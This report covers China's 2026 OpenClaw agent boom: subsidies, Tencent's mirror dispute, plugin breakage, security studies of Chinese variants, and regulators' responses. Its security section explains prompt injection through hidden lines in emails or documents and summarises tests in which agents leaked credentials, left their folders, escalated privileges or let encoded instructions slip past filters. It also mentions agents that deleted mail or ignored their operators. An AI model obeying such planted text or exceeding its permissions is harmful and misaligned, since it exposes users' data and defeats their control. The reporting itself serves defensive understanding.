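- Companies that bought or built an OpenClaw system could recover up to 40% of the cost, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year each.
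- Outstanding projects in areas such as manufacturing, health care and government services could receive 30% of their investment, up to 1 million yuan.
- Buyers of a "lobster box", a storage device with the agent ready to use, could get 30% of the market price.

Gordon also reports grants of up to 10 million yuan for one-person companies in Longgang.

Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, put more emphasis on factories. On 9 March, Yicai's *China's Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* reported the plan from the city's high-tech district. The highest award, 5 million yuan, was for breakthroughs in areas such as robots and automated inspection, according to the Wuxi government (2026). The plan also offered 500,000 yuan for a nationally approved model for industrial inspection or predicting when machines need maintenance, and up to three years of free office space for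 one-person companies. ChainCatcher reports that Wuxi's text was also a draft, and that it offered local cloud platforms up to 1 million yuan if they provided free installation and development tools.

These plans can't have started the first wave. By 7 March, servers with OpenClaw had been on sale for more than five weeks, and several of the products were already out. ByteDance launched ArkClaw two days after Longgang published its draft, and Zhipu launched AutoClaw three days after it. That was too short a time to build, price and launch a product in response to the draft, and the district had not yet approved the subsidy.

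The sums were also small for large companies. Longgang's limit of 2 million yuan is 0.02% of the 10 billion yuan Volcano Engine had planned to earn from models in 2026. The drafts were mainly addressed to solo founders and small software companies, to whom the money would matter much more.

If anything, the local governments followed the firms. Longgang district proposed to support free installation of OpenClaw the day after Tencent drew a crowd by offering it in the same city. The district must have started writing the proposal before Tencent's event, but clearly after OpenClaw had become popular. CFR describes local governments as competing to show that they were supporting priority technologies, and OpenClaw was an easy choice because it was famous and free.

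The drafts could still have helped later. They gave small companies a reason to buy OpenClaw systems, which would bring business to cloud providers. Investors seem to have noticed. Shares in UCloud, a smaller cloud company, rose by around 20% on 9 March, and China Daily connects the rise with the Longgang policy. Longgang also proposed to pay 30% of what local media-generation companies spent on leading Chinese models, so some of the money would reach the firms that sell tokens.

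#### The national "AI+" policy

Beijing's "AI+" policy is a more plausible cause because it came before the craze. It urges every sector of the economy to adopt AI and, according to CFR, grew out of an earlier policy called Internet Plus. Longgang's draft names the AI+ policy among its purposes.

"AI+" probably made firms more confident that officials would welcome agents, and it gave local governments a reason to pay for them. But because it applies to AI in general, it doesn't explain why firms chose OpenClaw, or why they released their versions in February and March rather than six months earlier. The central government also had concerns about OpenClaw. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* reports that regulators were already warning about the software's access to personal data when Longgang offered to help pay for it.

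## How did the Chinese firms deal with the OpenClaw project?

The firms could move quickly because OpenClaw's code was free to copy. But they depended on the ClawHub skill library and on code that the project's developers kept changing. Both dependencies caused trouble in March, most visibly for Tencent.

### The SkillHub dispute

Tencent Cloud launched SkillHub, its own skill library for Chinese users, on 11 March, according to The Next Web's *Tencent is building an enterprise empire* (2026). It held more than 13,000 skills copied from ClawHub. In a scathing post, *Tencent Cloud 'Reduced' the Lobster King's Load by 180 GB*, the software developer Ruohang Feng acknowledged that a small note on the site credited ClawHub.

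On 12 March, an X user called SnowShadow told Steinberger that Tencent had copied the whole library. Steinberger agreed and recalled an email from people who complained that his rate limits, which cap how many requests a visitor can make, stopped them from copying fast enough. It isn't clear from his post whether the email came from Tencent. "They copy yet they don't support the project in any way," he wrote, according to Caixin's *Tencent Denies Copying Claims by OpenClaw Creator* (2026). He also asked whether Tencent would consider helping instead of pushing his server costs into five digits.

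Tencent's AI account replied in the same thread. It described SkillHub as a local mirror (a copy on nearby servers) that gave Chinese users better access and always credited ClawHub. In its first week, SkillHub had sent users about 180 GB of data and taken only about 1 GB from ClawHub, according to TechNode's *Tencent responds to OpenClaw SkillHub dispute* (2026). Tencent added that members of its team already contributed code to OpenClaw.

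These figures cast some doubt on the launch date, because Tencent could not have had a full week of traffic by 12 March if SkillHub had opened on 11 March. The site was probably online, with less publicity, by about 5 March.

The reply did not satisfy Steinberger. In a post reproduced in Eric Chan's Yahoo Tech article *騰訊「抄襲」變「金主」？* ("Tencent goes from 'copycat' to 'patron'?", 2026), he objected to Tencent "launching a mirror without even sending an email". He had learned about SkillHub on X. He also wrote that the project was open to donations and help with maintenance.

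Accounts differ on whether Tencent apologised. According to a DoNews headline of 12 March, Tencent apologised and offered technical and financial support. Feng quotes another developer who complained that Tencent had answered with a calculation and no apology. Tencent may have apologised later in the day, or only in a statement to the Chinese press.

Tencent and Steinberger settled their dispute quickly. Tencent Cloud's Lighthouse team began sponsoring OpenClaw through GitHub on 15 March. By the evening of 16 March, Tencent and Tencent Cloud had joined OpenAI and Baidu on the project's official sponsor list, as Caixin's *Tencent Joins OpenClaw Sponsors After Data-Scraping Spat With Founder* (2026) reported. Steinberger shared the news with the comment "Love a good redemption arc". Tencent also arranged for a senior executive to meet him in California, according to Shopifreaks' *ByteDance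 backs OpenClaw's official China marketplace launch* (2026).

### Was the copying allowed, and what did it cost?

Steinberger's posts were about costs and courtesy, not licensing. TechNode describes ClawHub as MIT-licensed, like OpenClaw itself, so Tencent could copy and redistribute it without asking, though some of the many people who wrote the skills may have set other terms.

It is unclear how much Tencent's copying cost Steinberger. The Next Web reports that it pushed his server costs into five digits and slowed the official servers, while Chan writes that Steinberger warned monthly costs could reach five digits in US dollars. Neither report cites a bill or server logs.

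Tencent's figures seem at first to contradict Steinberger's claim of a five-digit bill. Feng notes that Tencent sells 200 GB of download traffic for about 68 yuan. At that price, the 1 GB that Tencent took would cost about 0.34 yuan, and the full 180 GB about 61 yuan ($9).

But the cost of running a library depends on more than the amount of data. A server has to process every request, however small the file, and a program that copies 13,000 skills may make many requests. Tencent's 1 GB works out at about 77 KB per skill, which is plausible for folders that contain mostly text. The 1 GB figure covers SkillHub's first week online, so it may leave out copying that Tencent did before the launch. Other people may also have been scraping ClawHub at the same time, in which case Tencent caused only part of the expense.

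Tencent may also overstate how much traffic SkillHub saved ClawHub. SkillHub served 180 GB after taking 1 GB from ClawHub, which is a saving of more than 99% only if all its users would otherwise have downloaded the same skills from ClawHub. Tencent said it built SkillHub because many of those users had trouble reaching ClawHub.

Tencent also lost goodwill over the copying, and it gained some power over the library's Chinese users. Whoever runs a popular mirror decides which skills appear first and which don't appear at all. Tech Newsday's *Tencent backs OpenClaw after scraping dispute with creator* reports that industry observers saw this as the longer-term risk, because a mirror could become a storefront where a large company controls recommendations and ways to make money. Steinberger did not oppose local copies, but he wanted Tencent to talk to the project first.

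### Why a Chinese copy was useful

ClawHub's servers were abroad, and connections from mainland China could be slow or fail. In an interview in Cheng's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition*, Zhong Yucheng, who runs Tencent's Lighthouse business, said SkillHub addressed "overseas access failures and compliance filtering". "Compliance filtering" presumably means leaving out skills that could cause trouble under Chinese rules, though Zhong did not explain the term. SkillHub also offered Chinese-language search, curated rankings and security scanning, according to the technology site KOCPC.

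People who could reach ClawHub sometimes ran into its rate limits. The tutorial *OpenClaw 接入个人版微信教程* ("Connecting OpenClaw to a personal WeChat account") describes a Windows user who tried to install Tencent's WeChat plugin with the recommended one-line command. ClawHub refused the request because it had received too many, and the user had to continue by hand. OpenClaw had just made such refusals more likely by changing its command for installing plugins. From the version of 22 March, the command looked in ClawHub first and used npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, only if ClawHub did not have the plugin.

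#### The official mirror

OpenClaw announced an official China mirror of ClawHub on 1 April, with servers and other infrastructure from ByteDance. The next day, ByteDance's Volcano Engine presented its part in the project at an event in Wuhan and became an official sponsor, joining OpenAI, Baidu and Tencent, as Caixin reported.

A summary attached to Caixin's report puts the mirror's size at more than 43,000 skills. The Next Web counted just over 13,700 on ClawHub in late March, and the library is unlikely to have tripled in about a week. The two figures may count different things, such as all uploads and only the skills that passed a check, but the larger one needs some caution because the summary is AI-generated.

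The firms disclosed little about how the sponsorships came about. According to an AI-generated timeline from Caixin, Steinberger praised one of Baidu's OpenClaw events on X in March and then discussed sponsorship with the company in private messages. ByteDance probably supported the official copy because its ArkClaw needed a reliable supply of skills and, unlike Tencent, it had no library in China. Its support gave it a library that its users could reach and avoided the criticism that Tencent had received.

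However, a notice on the official mirror's site stated that ByteDance provided only technical support and took no responsibility for the mirror's availability, according to TechNode's *OpenClaw launches official China mirror with infrastructure support from ByteDance* (2026). A company that built a product around the mirror would have no claim against ByteDance if the mirror went down.

### The update that broke the plugins

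WeChat launched its ClawBot plugin on 22 March and was rolling it out gradually, according to TechNode's *Tencent's WeChat launches ClawBot plugin supporting OpenClaw AI framework* (2026). An OpenClaw update interrupted the rollout. DoNews reported on 24 March that the update had disabled a large number of plugins, including ClawBot, and that OpenClaw's developers had promised a quick repair.

A plugin is a separate program that uses functions from a main program, and it must specify where each function is in the main program's code. OpenClaw's developers reorganised these locations in version 2026.3.22. According to the release notes, *openclaw 2026.3.22*, they removed an old interface "with no compatibility shim", meaning that they left no code to redirect plugins that still used it. They also replaced three functions through which chat plugins described their capabilities to the agent.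 Plugins that tried to use the old functions got an error.

The change addressed two problems with the old plugin system. A plugin that needed one function could load dozens of others, which made OpenClaw slow to start, and outside developers could not tell which functions were safe to rely on. But Tencent, which maintains the WeChat plugin separately from OpenClaw's code, had no compatible version ready.

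In the post *OpenClaw upgrade safer path*, one user reported that version 1.0.3 of the WeChat plugin failed after an update to OpenClaw 2026.3.23. The user repaired the files by hand and advised others to wait for Tencent, or to tell OpenClaw that the plugin was broken and let the agent try to fix it.

Tencent repaired its WeChat plugin in version 2.0.1. The new version takes each function from one of more than ten smaller modules instead of taking everything from a single entry point, according to JayLab's *微信插件 1.0.3 → 2.0.1 源码 Diff 深度分析* ("In-depth analysis of the source changes in the WeChat plugin"). It also checks the OpenClaw version when it starts and prompts the user to update if it is too old. Tencent kept 1.0.3 available for people who did not want to update OpenClaw.

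The failure mainly affected people who ran OpenClaw themselves and installed the update promptly. Firms with hosted versions could test an update before passing it on to users, but the longer they waited, the more changes they had to catch up on.

OpenClaw's developers later adopted a stricter policy for removing functions that plugins use. According to OpenClaw's *SDK migration*, they must first add a replacement, keep the old function working for a time, show a warning that names the new one, and test both. Ordinary minor updates should no longer break existing plugins. The policy either did not end the instability at once or came too late to prevent problems with two releases in late April, which Steinberger wrote about in a post called "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week."

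Tencent still has to keep its WeChat plugin compatible with new OpenClaw releases. Version 2.4.6 of the plugin needs an OpenClaw version from 12 May or later, according to OpenClaw's guide to the WeChat connection. The guide also describes a bug in OpenClaw's clean-up code that the plugin exposed. The plugin can start a helper process beside the gateway, and the bug could make that helper shut down the gateway that had started it. On some machines, the gateway then restarted repeatedly. The bug could also have affected other plugins, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in their own code.

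### What the firms gave back

Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all became sponsors, but the reports don't give the amounts, so they don't show whether Tencent's money covered the server costs that Steinberger had complained about. TechNode's *Tencent Cloud becomes sponsor of OpenClaw AI community* (2026) also counts servers for one-click deployment as part of Tencent's support. The servers helped users in China, but Tencent Cloud had been selling them since January.

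Code contributions are hard to trace to a company. The release notes for OpenClaw 2026.3.22 credit individual developers with adding models from MiniMax and Xiaomi, and with listing community plugins for DingTalk, QQ and WeCom. The notes give only usernames, so these developers may have been employees or volunteers. Their additions help OpenClaw's users and also bring customers to the companies whose models and chat apps they add. The search skill that Baidu published on ClawHub likewise benefits both users and the company. Users had downloaded it more than 36,000 times by 13 March, according to DoNews.

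Tencent made its largest documented contribution later, when it committed full-time maintainers, the people who review and repair a project's code. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw Crosses 368K GitHub Stars as NVIDIA NemoClaw Ships Alpha* (2026) reported the commitment in May. OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, a post from the summer, confirms it and adds that the maintainers work on security, stability and ClawHub. Tencent's internal security team also has a direct channel to the project for sharing vulnerability information. The post doesn't give the number of maintainers, but the commitment goes well beyond a donation and includes the help with ClawHub that Steinberger had asked for in March.

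That post names no other Chinese firm, and credits OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Red Hat with money, code or staff. ByteDance's absence is a little surprising, because Claw Times' *OpenClaw founder Steinberger China US AI agent adoption gap* had listed it with Nvidia and Tencent as a backer of the planned foundation. The foundation works with more than 30 organisations and names only some of them, so ByteDance may be one of the others.

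DoNews reported that the security company 360 found a flaw in the gateway that could let an attacker crash it, and that Steinberger confirmed the discovery in March. The report was useful, but a security report leaves most of the work to the project's maintainers. In *State of the Claw*, a talk given about five months after OpenClaw's first release, Steinberger said the project had received 1,142 security reports, more than 16 a day, and that few came with a usable fix. He credited engineers from companies, mainly Nvidia, with helping to check the reports and strengthen the code.

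## How safe were these products, and what did Chinese authorities do?

The Chinese versions were easier to install than OpenClaw, but not clearly safer. Researchers tested five of them in spring 2026, and all five carried out some harmful instructions. Four carried out more than OpenClaw did. Chinese authorities responded mostly with warnings and advice. The bans the press reported in March applied to people at some state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, not to the general public.

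### What can go wrong?

An OpenClaw agent reads private data, reads text written by strangers, and can send messages and files to the outside world. One researcher called this combination a "lethal trifecta", according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. An attacker whose text the agent reads may be able to make it collect and send out the private data.

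The simplest danger, which doesn't involve the language model, is that strangers can send commands to the gateway if it is reachable over the internet and doesn't require a password. A centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned on 13 March that OpenClaw's default settings left many copies open in this way (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). The security company SecurityScorecard counted more than 135,000 exposed copies in February, according to a Chinese college's notice on OpenClaw. The count covers copies that outsiders could detect and doesn't show how many were broken into.

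Prompt injection works even if the gateway is closed to strangers. Suppose a user asks her agent to summarise an emailed report that contains a hidden line telling the agent to send her passwords to some address. The agent adds the report to the same running text that holds her request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish her words from the report's. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing of trusted and untrusted text in all four agents they examined. The safety rules in an agent's standing instructions are also just text, so text the model processes later can override them.

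Skills carry a similar risk because they put a stranger's instructions into the agent's working material, sometimes with a program attached. In February the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the network company Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available skills had at least one vulnerability. Most of those skills were probably careless rather than malicious, but an attacker can exploit them too.

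Attackers often want to steal credentials. OpenClaw stored API keys in plain text by default, according to a security notice from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, so anyone who got into the machine could copy them and run up a bill in the owner's name. The university told people to replace their keys and to keep bank details, university logins and confidential research away from the agent.

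The agent can also do damage without an attacker. One user reported that an agent with access to iMessage sent hundreds of unwanted messages. CNCERT, China's national computer emergency centre, warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand a request and delete important email.

It is often hard to tell which of these risks caused a particular loss. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) retells a developer's story that thieves nearly emptied a friend's credit card. The friend had been using OpenClaw to write code, but had also opened a remote desktop to the internet with a browser running on it. The remote desktop alone could explain the theft.

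### What tests of the original software found

Most of the published research concerns OpenClaw itself. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) gave it 47 harmful tasks, such as following instructions hidden in a document or reading files outside its permitted folder. They ran every task with six language models, allowing up to three exchanges each time. They then repeated the tests with an added defence that checked each action before OpenClaw carried it out and held risky ones for a person's approval.

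| Model | Attacks blocked, of 47 | Blocked with the added layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 43 |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23 | 31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 9 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the added layer. Without the layer, OpenClaw blocked 83% of the attacks with Claude but only 17% with DeepSeek. The layer helped most with GPT-5.3 Codex, where it caught eight of the 24 attacks that had got through. With Kimi K2.5, it caught two of 34.

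This is a disappointing result for human approval, which many people regard as the obvious safeguard. It happened because a person sees only the actions the software flags. The layer checked each action separately for known warning signs, so an attack made up of harmless-looking steps could pass without anyone being asked. Shan and colleagues left tests with real human approvers to future work. Real users might catch more than the rules did, or get tired and approve everything.

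The table matters for the Chinese products because Claude isn't officially available on the mainland, and several of the finished services ran on Kimi or other Chinese models. Chinese models shouldn't be grouped together here, though, since Alibaba's Qwen came second. In the one test of a document with hidden instructions, OpenClaw refused to follow them when it ran on Claude or Qwen, and followed them when it ran on Kimi, Gemini or DeepSeek, whether or not the added layer was on. One scenario is not enough to rank the models on prompt injection.

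OpenClaw was weakest at keeping the agent inside its folder. Shan and colleagues tested three scenarios in which the agent tried to reach files outside that folder, and OpenClaw blocked only 17% of these attempts on average. Even with Claude, it blocked one in three.

Pirch and colleagues explain why such limits fail. They examined OpenClaw and three similar programs, IronClaw, Nanobot and Nvidia's NemoClaw, none of which the Chinese firms made. In all four, the code that enforces the limits on files runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who gains control of one may also gain control of the other. Operating systems solved much the same problem decades ago by separating such parts, and Pirch and colleagues think these established methods can fix many of the agents' flaws. But they consider some of the agents' abilities insecure by design.

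They also counted more than 100 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since November 2025, five of them critical and 41 high-severity. A copy that misses a few months of updates therefore has well-known flaws, though the high count partly reflects how many people were looking for them.

### Did the Chinese versions do better?

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the security of OpenClaw with that of AutoClaw, QClaw, Kimi Claw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw. The researchers, who work at Xidian University in Xi'an and the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories that follow the course of a typical break-in, from looking around a system to stealing or destroying data.

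Many of the "attacks" at the start of that course are requests an owner might reasonably make, such as listing the computer's network connections, so an agent that carries them out hasn't necessarily failed. The last column below therefore leaves out the 43 reconnaissance and discovery cases, in which the agent only gathered information about systems.

| Product | Attacks that succeeded, of 205 | Without information-gathering, of 162 |
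|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | 33 | 12 |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 14 |
| OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 24 |
| ArkClaw | 61 | 32 |
| Kimi Claw | 84 | 50 |
| AutoClaw | 102 | 67 |
| QClaw | 113 | 75 |

The order stays the same either way. MaxClaw did slightly better than the original, and QClaw and AutoClaw did much worse.

The products ran on different models, so these totals can't be used to rank the firms' engineering. QClaw ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which a normal user in China would not have had, and AutoClaw ran on Zhipu's GLM-4.6V. The fairest comparison is between OpenClaw and Kimi Claw, which both ran on Kimi K2.5. Kimi Claw carried out 84 of the harmful tasks and OpenClaw 50. Excluding the information-gathering cases, Kimi Claw carried out 50 and OpenClaw 24.

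Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to Moonshot's packaging, which they think lets the agent use more tools and take more steps with fewer checks. That is plausible, but Moonshot's server may instead have had more programs installed, so that commands worked which would have failed on a bare machine. In either case, making the agent more useful would also have made it easier to misuse.

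Whether Kimi Claw was safer than OpenClaw depended on the task. Kimi Claw never sent out stolen data in 15 attempts, while OpenClaw with the same model did so three times. But when asked to move from its own machine to others on the network, Kimi Claw complied in eight of 12 cases and OpenClaw in one.

The researchers report just over 1,200 rounds of tests, which suggests about one attempt per case. Agents don't behave identically every time, so small differences, such as that between MaxClaw and OpenClaw, may be due to chance. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the test. OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 blocked 28% of the attacks in Shan and colleagues' study and 76% in this one. Both teams used the same software and model, so most of that gap must come from the tasks they chose and what they counted as a failure.

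The study dates from April, and the firms may have fixed some of these problems since.

### The firms' safety claims

#### Zhipu

Zhipu made the most specific safety claims. Liu Xiao, who heads its AutoGLM department, told Yicai that AutoClaw's installer prevents exposure to the public internet, Zhang reported. Liu also said that the product sets rules for the working folder, and that it gives reminders and imposes restrictions before important operations.

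Closing the ports (the numbered entrances through which other computers can connect) protects against strangers reaching the gateway. This improves on a default that left the job to the user, since a beginner would probably not have done it alone. It doesn't prevent prompt injection or block malicious skills, because the agent itself fetches the web page, email or skill.

The folder limit should reduce the harm from both attacks and mistakes, since an agent can't delete files it can't reach, but the evidence that it works is poor. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that AutoClaw didn't check file locations strictly enough, so it could read or change files outside its workspace. Shan and colleagues found the same weakness in the original OpenClaw. Users can turn AutoClaw's limit on or off, so the result may depend partly on the setting. Either way, a limit of this kind is safer if the operating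 system enforces it.

Warnings before important operations are the best protection against accidents, such as an agent emptying the wrong folder, but they work only if the software recognises which operations are important. When Wang, Gao and colleagues presented some harmful tasks to AutoClaw as urgent repairs or orders from an administrator, the agent tended to treat them as legitimate maintenance. It complied with seven of the ten requests to obtain higher privileges on the computer.

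#### Tencent

QClaw's sandbox, taken from Tencent's PC Manager, can contain a malicious program that a skill brings along, and limit what a mistaken command destroys.

QClaw nevertheless had the worst results in the study, leaking credentials in 12 of 14 cases and sending data out in 12 of 15. These results show that a sandbox is not enough by itself, though they don't prove that QClaw's is badly made. A user who wants an agent to answer email and find documents has to give it access outside the sandbox, and an attacker can then misuse that access.

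#### Moonshot and ByteDance

Moonshot put a keyword filter in front of Kimi Claw. If a user's message contains certain terms, such as the location of a sensitive system file, the website reports that sending failed and the agent never receives the message. The filter stops crude attempts but does little against requests that avoid those terms. It also can't catch instructions that the agent later finds in a web page, because it checks only what the user types.

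ByteDance advertised a security scan in ArkClaw to prevent data leaks. ArkClaw sent data out in two of 15 cases and revealed credentials in three of 14, far fewer than QClaw but about the same as OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5. The scan may have helped, but no version of ArkClaw without it exists for comparison. ArkClaw was notably weak against encoded harmful instructions, which passed the checks on incoming text before the model decoded them.

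#### Isolation in the cloud

Keeping the agent off the user's own computer, as the hosted versions do, is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it doesn't rely on the model or a list of forbidden words.

The keys stored on the server and the connected accounts are still at risk. A rented server is also on the internet from the start, so a customer who sets it up badly may expose it to everyone. Alibaba Cloud acknowledges in *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* that attackers can exploit wrong settings or malicious plugins to steal credentials or take over the server completely. Finished services such as Kimi Claw leave fewer of these settings to the customer.

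The provider must also keep one customer's agent away from other machines. Kimi Claw gave eight compliant responses in the tests of movement between machines, which is a reason for concern. But an agent that tries to log in to a neighbouring server may not succeed, and the study doesn't report that anyone reached another customer's data.

### The official warnings in March

The authorities reacted within days of the main launches. On 9 March the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a long interview with an expert from an institution linked to the technology ministry. The expert urged caution with agents in fields such as finance and energy. According to Cheng, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had warned by the next day that some OpenClaw installations carried "extremely high" risks.

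CNCERT issued its own alert on 10 March, warning that weak default settings could let an attacker take full control. It said prompt injection, mistaken deletion and malicious plugins had already caused serious problems.

#### Six dos and six don'ts

The industry ministry's vulnerability database, the NVDB, followed on 11 March with "six dos and six don'ts", a date that Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) confirms. The database's staff wrote them with agent providers and security companies. The text of the OpenClaw advice pairs each recommendation with a warning:

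1. Use the latest official version, and avoid third-party mirrors and old versions.
2. Check whether the agent is reachable from the internet, and take it offline if it is. Anyone who really needs remote access should use an encrypted connection and strong authentication.
3. Give the agent only the permissions that the task needs, and never an administrator's account. A person should confirm deletions, outgoing data and changes to system settings.
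4. Read a skill's code before installing it, and reject skills that ask for a password or want to run scripts.
5. Guard against fraud and browser hijacking, and keep the agent away from unknown websites and untrusted documents.
6. Install security fixes, follow official warnings and leave detailed logging switched on.

The advice also covers four kinds of use. For example, it recommends that companies that let an agent trade shares have a person review its decisions and install an emergency stop in case it places orders repeatedly. It also recommends that offices keep the agent on a separate part of the network and forbid staff to use unapproved agents on the internal network.

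Most of this is sensible, but a beginner could follow only part of it. Someone who bought a one-click product because she can't use a terminal won't review a skill's code. And an agent that avoids all untrusted documents can't sort an inbox, which consists largely of text from other people.

The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with the Chinese products. Read literally, its warning against third-party mirrors would rule out Tencent's SkillHub, if the warning covers skills, and perhaps AutoClaw and QClaw too, since they are modified copies from other companies. This was probably not the intention, because agent providers helped write the advice. Alibaba also told its Wuying customers not to update OpenClaw themselves, so they could use the latest version only after Alibaba supplied it.

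#### The police alert and CNCERT's guide

Two days later, the centre under the Ministry of Public Security issued its alert about exposed copies. The centre criticised both the software's design and how people set it up. It warned that agents could exceed their permissions during a task, ignore the user's instructions, and delete or steal data.

On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published a guide with separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. According to Cui, individuals should install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, or in a virtual machine or container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. They should not install it on the computer they use for everyday work, run it as an administrator, or let it store or process sensitive personal data.

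Cloud providers should assess the security of their services, strengthen the basic protection of the servers they rent out, build in safeguards, and protect customers' data and the supply chain (the outside software that a service depends on).

The advice to individuals suits the hosted versions better than the local ones. Kimi Claw and ArkClaw already run on a separate machine. QClaw and AutoClaw run on the user's own computer, which CNCERT advised against, so that they can work with the user's files. A user could follow the guide by running AutoClaw on an old laptop, but would lose most of the benefit.

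Industrial companies received a stricter warning in an undated text that Huanqiu published after the six dos and don'ts. They were advised that, in principle, they should give OpenClaw no system-level permissions, because an agent involved in controlling machinery could issue a wrong command, ignore the operator and stop a production line or damage equipment. It could also publish confidential process data by mistake.

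### What was banned, and for whom?

Bloomberg reported on 11 March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had in recent days received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The notices differed:

- Some banned certain employees, including people at state-run banks and some government agencies, from installing it on office computers, and on personal phones that used the employer's network.
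- Others required only prior approval.
- Several organisations had to report any copies already installed, so that their superiors could check and possibly remove them.
- One person told Bloomberg that the ban also applied to the families of military personnel.

The Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* is too sweeping, since some of the notices allowed OpenClaw with permission. The article mentions a separate warning from the People's Bank of China, the central bank, about AI in finance.

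The evidence for the notices is good but not complete. Bloomberg relied on several anonymous sources, and neither the industry ministry nor the agency that supervises state-owned companies immediately answered its questions. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to its brief *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026). But bank employees independently told Liao and Chen that their internal networks strictly limited such tools. Some brokerages, by contrast, were trying OpenClaw for sorting data, writing reports and researching trading strategies.

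Private companies and ordinary users were free to keep using OpenClaw. Several local governments were offering subsidies for it in the same week.

#### Did the restrictions cover the Chinese versions?

It is unclear whether the restrictions covered Chinese firms' own OpenClaw products. Bloomberg's report refers to "OpenClaw software" and "related apps", and doesn't mention any exemption for domestic products. AutoClaw and QClaw were probably covered, because they contain OpenClaw and people install them on a computer. An official worried about an agent's access to office files would have the same concern about either product.

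It is harder to tell whether a notice covers hosted versions, because an employee who opens ArkClaw in a browser installs nothing, though she could still upload a confidential document to it. WorkBuddy is harder still to classify. Tencent wrote its core itself, so a notice that names only OpenClaw might not apply to it.

Individual institutions seem to have decided for themselves which products to cover. In its notice, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a check of "OpenClaw and other open-source AI agents". That would include Alibaba's CoPaw but not a closed product such as WorkBuddy. The university asked people to secure their copies but didn't ban the agents.

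The software's origin may have mattered as well as its design. Cheng wrote that the popularity of "a foreign AI tool" had raised concerns, and Bloomberg linked the restrictions to Beijing's long-standing fear of foreign access to Chinese data. If foreign access was the main worry, a domestic version on a domestic server would be more acceptable than the original with an American model. The technical warnings don't support this distinction, because prompt injection and malicious skills work the same way whoever owns the server.

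### Later rules on agents

In May the government moved from warning about one program to setting policy for agents in general. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own. This definition covers all the products in the wave, including WorkBuddy and the phone agents, whether or not they contain OpenClaw's code.

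The guidelines promote agents as much as they restrain them. They list 19 areas of use, from scientific research to public services, and treat safety as a minimum condition for all of them. According to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism, the agencies want tools that can detect and interrupt an agent's forbidden behaviour and undo the damage. They also support mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security. A general office assistant falls outside those four fields unless, for instance, a hospital uses it.

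In June, China adopted its first national standard for connecting agents to one another, which gives each agent a digital identity (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). This identity could help establish which agent placed an order or sent a file, but it wouldn't stop a properly identified agent from obeying a hidden instruction.

In July, Chinese internet firms signed a voluntary agreement on protecting personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that an industry body, the China Internet Association, presented it at a forum in Beijing, and that Baidu was among the firms involved. Because the agreement is self-regulation, it has less force than a law.

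Another set of rules, in force from 15 July, covers AI that imitates a person to keep up an emotional relationship. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both removed the agents that users had created in their chatbot apps on or shortly before that date, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*. The rules exclude workplace assistants, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), so they don't apply to a product like WorkBuddy. They would affect an OpenClaw version only if the firm offered it as a companion.

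### Who is liable when an agent does harm?

In March, Gao Wen, a computer scientist and a deputy to China's legislature, told the state broadcaster CCTV that open-source tools like OpenClaw leave it unclear who is responsible for security. According to Zhang's account of the interview, Gao said that users have to protect themselves, but that platforms offering similar services must accept more responsibility and carry out security risk assessments.

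Suppose a QClaw user installs a skill to tidy her mailbox, and the agent deletes a year of business email. Steinberger wrote most of the underlying program but released it without a warranty. A stranger wrote the skill, and another company may have supplied the model that produced the error. Tencent combined these parts into the product it offered her, and she gave that product access to her mail.

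The argument for holding the platform responsible is that it has the most control. It chooses the default settings and the models on offer, and it can fix every customer's copy with one update. It advertises to people who can't judge the risk and who never see the original OpenClaw's warnings because the platform's version is made easy to use. The licence that protects Steinberger doesn't determine what Tencent owes its own customers.

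Firms can reply that they don't control what users connect to the agent or ask it to do. Liu of Zhipu argued along these lines when he told Yicai that OpenClaw's skills and plugins are hard for non-technical people to manage and that users need to improve their own understanding. This argument is fair when someone adds unknown skills to a program from GitHub. It is less convincing when a company advertises one-click installation, and weaker still if the agent finds and installs the skill itself, as Kimi Claw can.

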